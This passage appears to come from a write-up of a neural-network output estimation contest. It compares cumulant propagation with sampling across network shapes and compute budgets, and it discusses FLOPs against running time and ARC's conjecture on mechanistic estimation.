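The near tie in the table at 256 × 32 applies only to a budget of 512 samples, which is 0.8% of what the contest allowed. The contest's 10% compute floor can change which method wins, because an analytic estimate that uses only 0.8% gets no credit for staying below 10%, while a sampler can use the remaining compute to become more accurate. Henry argues that the floor cannot change the winner, because a sampler can always use fewer samples. At this shape, covariance propagation would score about 8.4 × 10⁻⁶, 13 times worse than plain sampling.

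### Phase 2: 1,024 wide and 16 deep

On the wider and shallower networks of Phase 2, cumulant propagation scored far better than sampling. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes a third-order entry with an MSE of 2.13 × 10⁻⁸ at 25% of the budget. It scored 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ and ranked tenth of 139 on 10 September 2026. Pure sampling scored about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, more than 200 times worse.

ARC's own factorized algorithm would have taken 3.7 times the budget, so 504aldo had to reduce the compute considerably. Each ReLU layer adds its own contribution to the third cumulants, and the program carries up to 15 of these contributions through the later layers. The main improvements were:

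1. Starting from a simplified version in ARC's code, 504aldo rearranged the formulas so that each contribution needs four large matrix products per layer instead of about seven. This reduced compute to 50% of the budget without changing the result.
2. The program approximates the fourth cumulants from the covariance matrix, using one fitted number per layer. This halved the MSE from 4.46 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.26 × 10⁻⁸ and took almost no extra compute.
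3. Storing older contributions in a smaller shared subspace and using Strassen–Winograd multiplication roughly halved the compute again.

Covariance propagation had an MSE of 3.93 × 10⁻⁶, and the improvement over it depends on how different neurons vary together. When 504aldo corrected covariance propagation using only the skewness and kurtosis of individual neurons, the MSE stayed at 4 to 5 × 10⁻⁶.

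The change in accuracy from Phase 1 is close to what ARC's conjecture predicts. The ratio of depth to width fell by a factor of 8, so the third-order error relative to the output variance should fall by a factor of 8³ = 512. The measured errors imply a factor of 280 to 460, based on skibidi toilet's and Team Puffi's results for third-order propagation in Phase 1 and 504aldo's result before the fourth-cumulant correction.

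A better sampler would probably not have closed the gap. Even one with the sevenfold advantage of Team Puffi's Phase 1 entry would score about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, still 30 times worse than 504aldo. The full Kerdock set is also too large for the budget, since at width n = 1,024 it has n(n + 2) directions, or about 1.05 million, 16 times as many as allowed.

Hybrids do little better. 504aldo calculated that a control variate would have to reduce the sampling variance by a factor of 33 to 300 to improve the analytic estimate, but the best achievable factor was 1.5. With an output variance of about 0.07, the analytic estimate is as accurate as 3.3 million plain samples, or 50 times the budget, so by the averaging formula, combining it with a full budget of plain samples would lower its MSE by only about 2%. The blend in *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* improved on covariance propagation by 25%,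 but its score of 3.04 × 10⁻⁷ is 56 times worse than 504aldo's.

The leaders on 10 September had MSEs of 1.7 to 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ at 14.5% to 16% of the budget, which gives scores of around 3 × 10⁻⁹. They had not published their methods, but 504aldo suspects that they track more of the fourth cumulants, because the lowest of these errors is below the limit 504aldo measured for the simple approximation.

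### Whether the choice of shape decides the winner

The organisers changed the network's shape after seeing sampling do well, openly aiming for one on which their preferred approach would win. One could object to this, though the Phase 1 shape had favoured sampling, because AIcrowd had made the network four times deeper without making it wider. With these changes in shape, covariance propagation went from about 1.4 times worse than plain sampling in the warm-up to 13 times worse in Phase 1 and 3 times better in Phase 2, by the contest's scoring rule.

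The shape explains only part of 504aldo's lead. By the n²/L⁴ rule, ARC's original third-order algorithm has the same advantage at 1,024 × 16 as at 256 × 8, the warm-up shape. The rest of the lead comes from the reductions in compute and the fourth-cumulant correction.

ARC's theorem is about wide networks of fixed depth, so Phase 2 is closer to what it covers than Phase 1, which tests something the theorem leaves out. Wu and colleagues list large depth as an open problem and believe an analytic method whose error doesn't grow with depth is possible, but no entrant has documented one.

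### FLOPs or running time

Wu and colleagues count FLOPs so that the comparison depends less on how well each program is written. AIcrowd gives a similar reason, that faster hardware should not give an advantage. When compared by running time on B200 GPUs, ARC's algorithms still beat sampling on networks with 2 hidden layers, but they generally did worse than in the FLOP comparison.

There are two main reasons. First, a small share of the operations runs in slow Python code and takes most of the time. Second, ARC's program stores symmetric tensors in full and repeats calculations that a better program could skip. The published FLOP counts leave out this repeated work. In wide networks, the program does about 2.6 times the counted work when multiplying third-order tensors by the weights, and 6.4 times for fourth-order tensors.

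FLOPs are the better measure for comparing algorithms, but someone who needs an estimate now would care about running time. A tenfold lead in FLOPs could disappear when measured in running time. The more than 200-fold lead in Phase 2 is less likely to disappear, particularly because 504aldo's program spends most of its FLOPs on large matrix products, which computers handle efficiently.

Neither measure includes memory or the compute used to fit an estimator beforehand. 504aldo's program used up to 5.5 GB, and according to *A technique census of Phase 1*, ARC's fourth-order code ran out of memory at 61.5 GB on a network 16 layers deep. A sampler can limit its memory use by processing its inputs in small batches. Fitting took little compute for 504aldo's few coefficients but a lot for keenanpepper's model.

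### ARC's matching conjecture

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it is derived from the network's structure instead of from samples. Wu and colleagues conjecture that a mechanistic method can match or beat any estimation procedure if it also has access to the process that produced the network's weights, such as the training history. Their intuition is that choosing deliberately what to check should never be worse than checking cases blindly. The conjecture, which they call bold, would imply, for example, that a mechanistic method could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

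The contest's routing and control-variate samplers use the weights to decide where to spend compute, and they beat plain sampling, which fits the intuition. But they still run inputs through the network. A mechanistic method would also have to match them, and no documented one comes close at 256 × 32. This isn't a counterexample to the conjecture, which says that a matching method exists, not that entrants would find it within a few weeks.

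The boundary between the two categories is also unclear. Using Kerdock directions involves no random choice except an optional rotation, but it still treats most of the network as a black box. For GELU and tanh, Wu and colleagues' own algorithm evaluates one-dimensional integrals at 100 fixed points, which they concede is arguably not mechanistic. If fixed point sets counted as mechanistic, the conjecture would be easier to satisfy but less relevant to understanding networks from their weights.

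Phase 2 supports the conjecture at one shape and budget. The harder case, which Wu and colleagues also list as open, is a fixed network with a growing budget. Plain sampling keeps improving as the budget grows, and would match 504aldo's estimate at about 50 times the Phase 2 budget. By ARC's operation counts, full fourth-order propagation would take over 3,000 times the Phase 2 budget, so between those two budgets a mechanistic method would need a way to become more accurate with less compute. Higher orders may not be enough either, because in amalgonim's tests at 256 × 32, estimates calculated from exact moments improved up to fourth order and then got worse.
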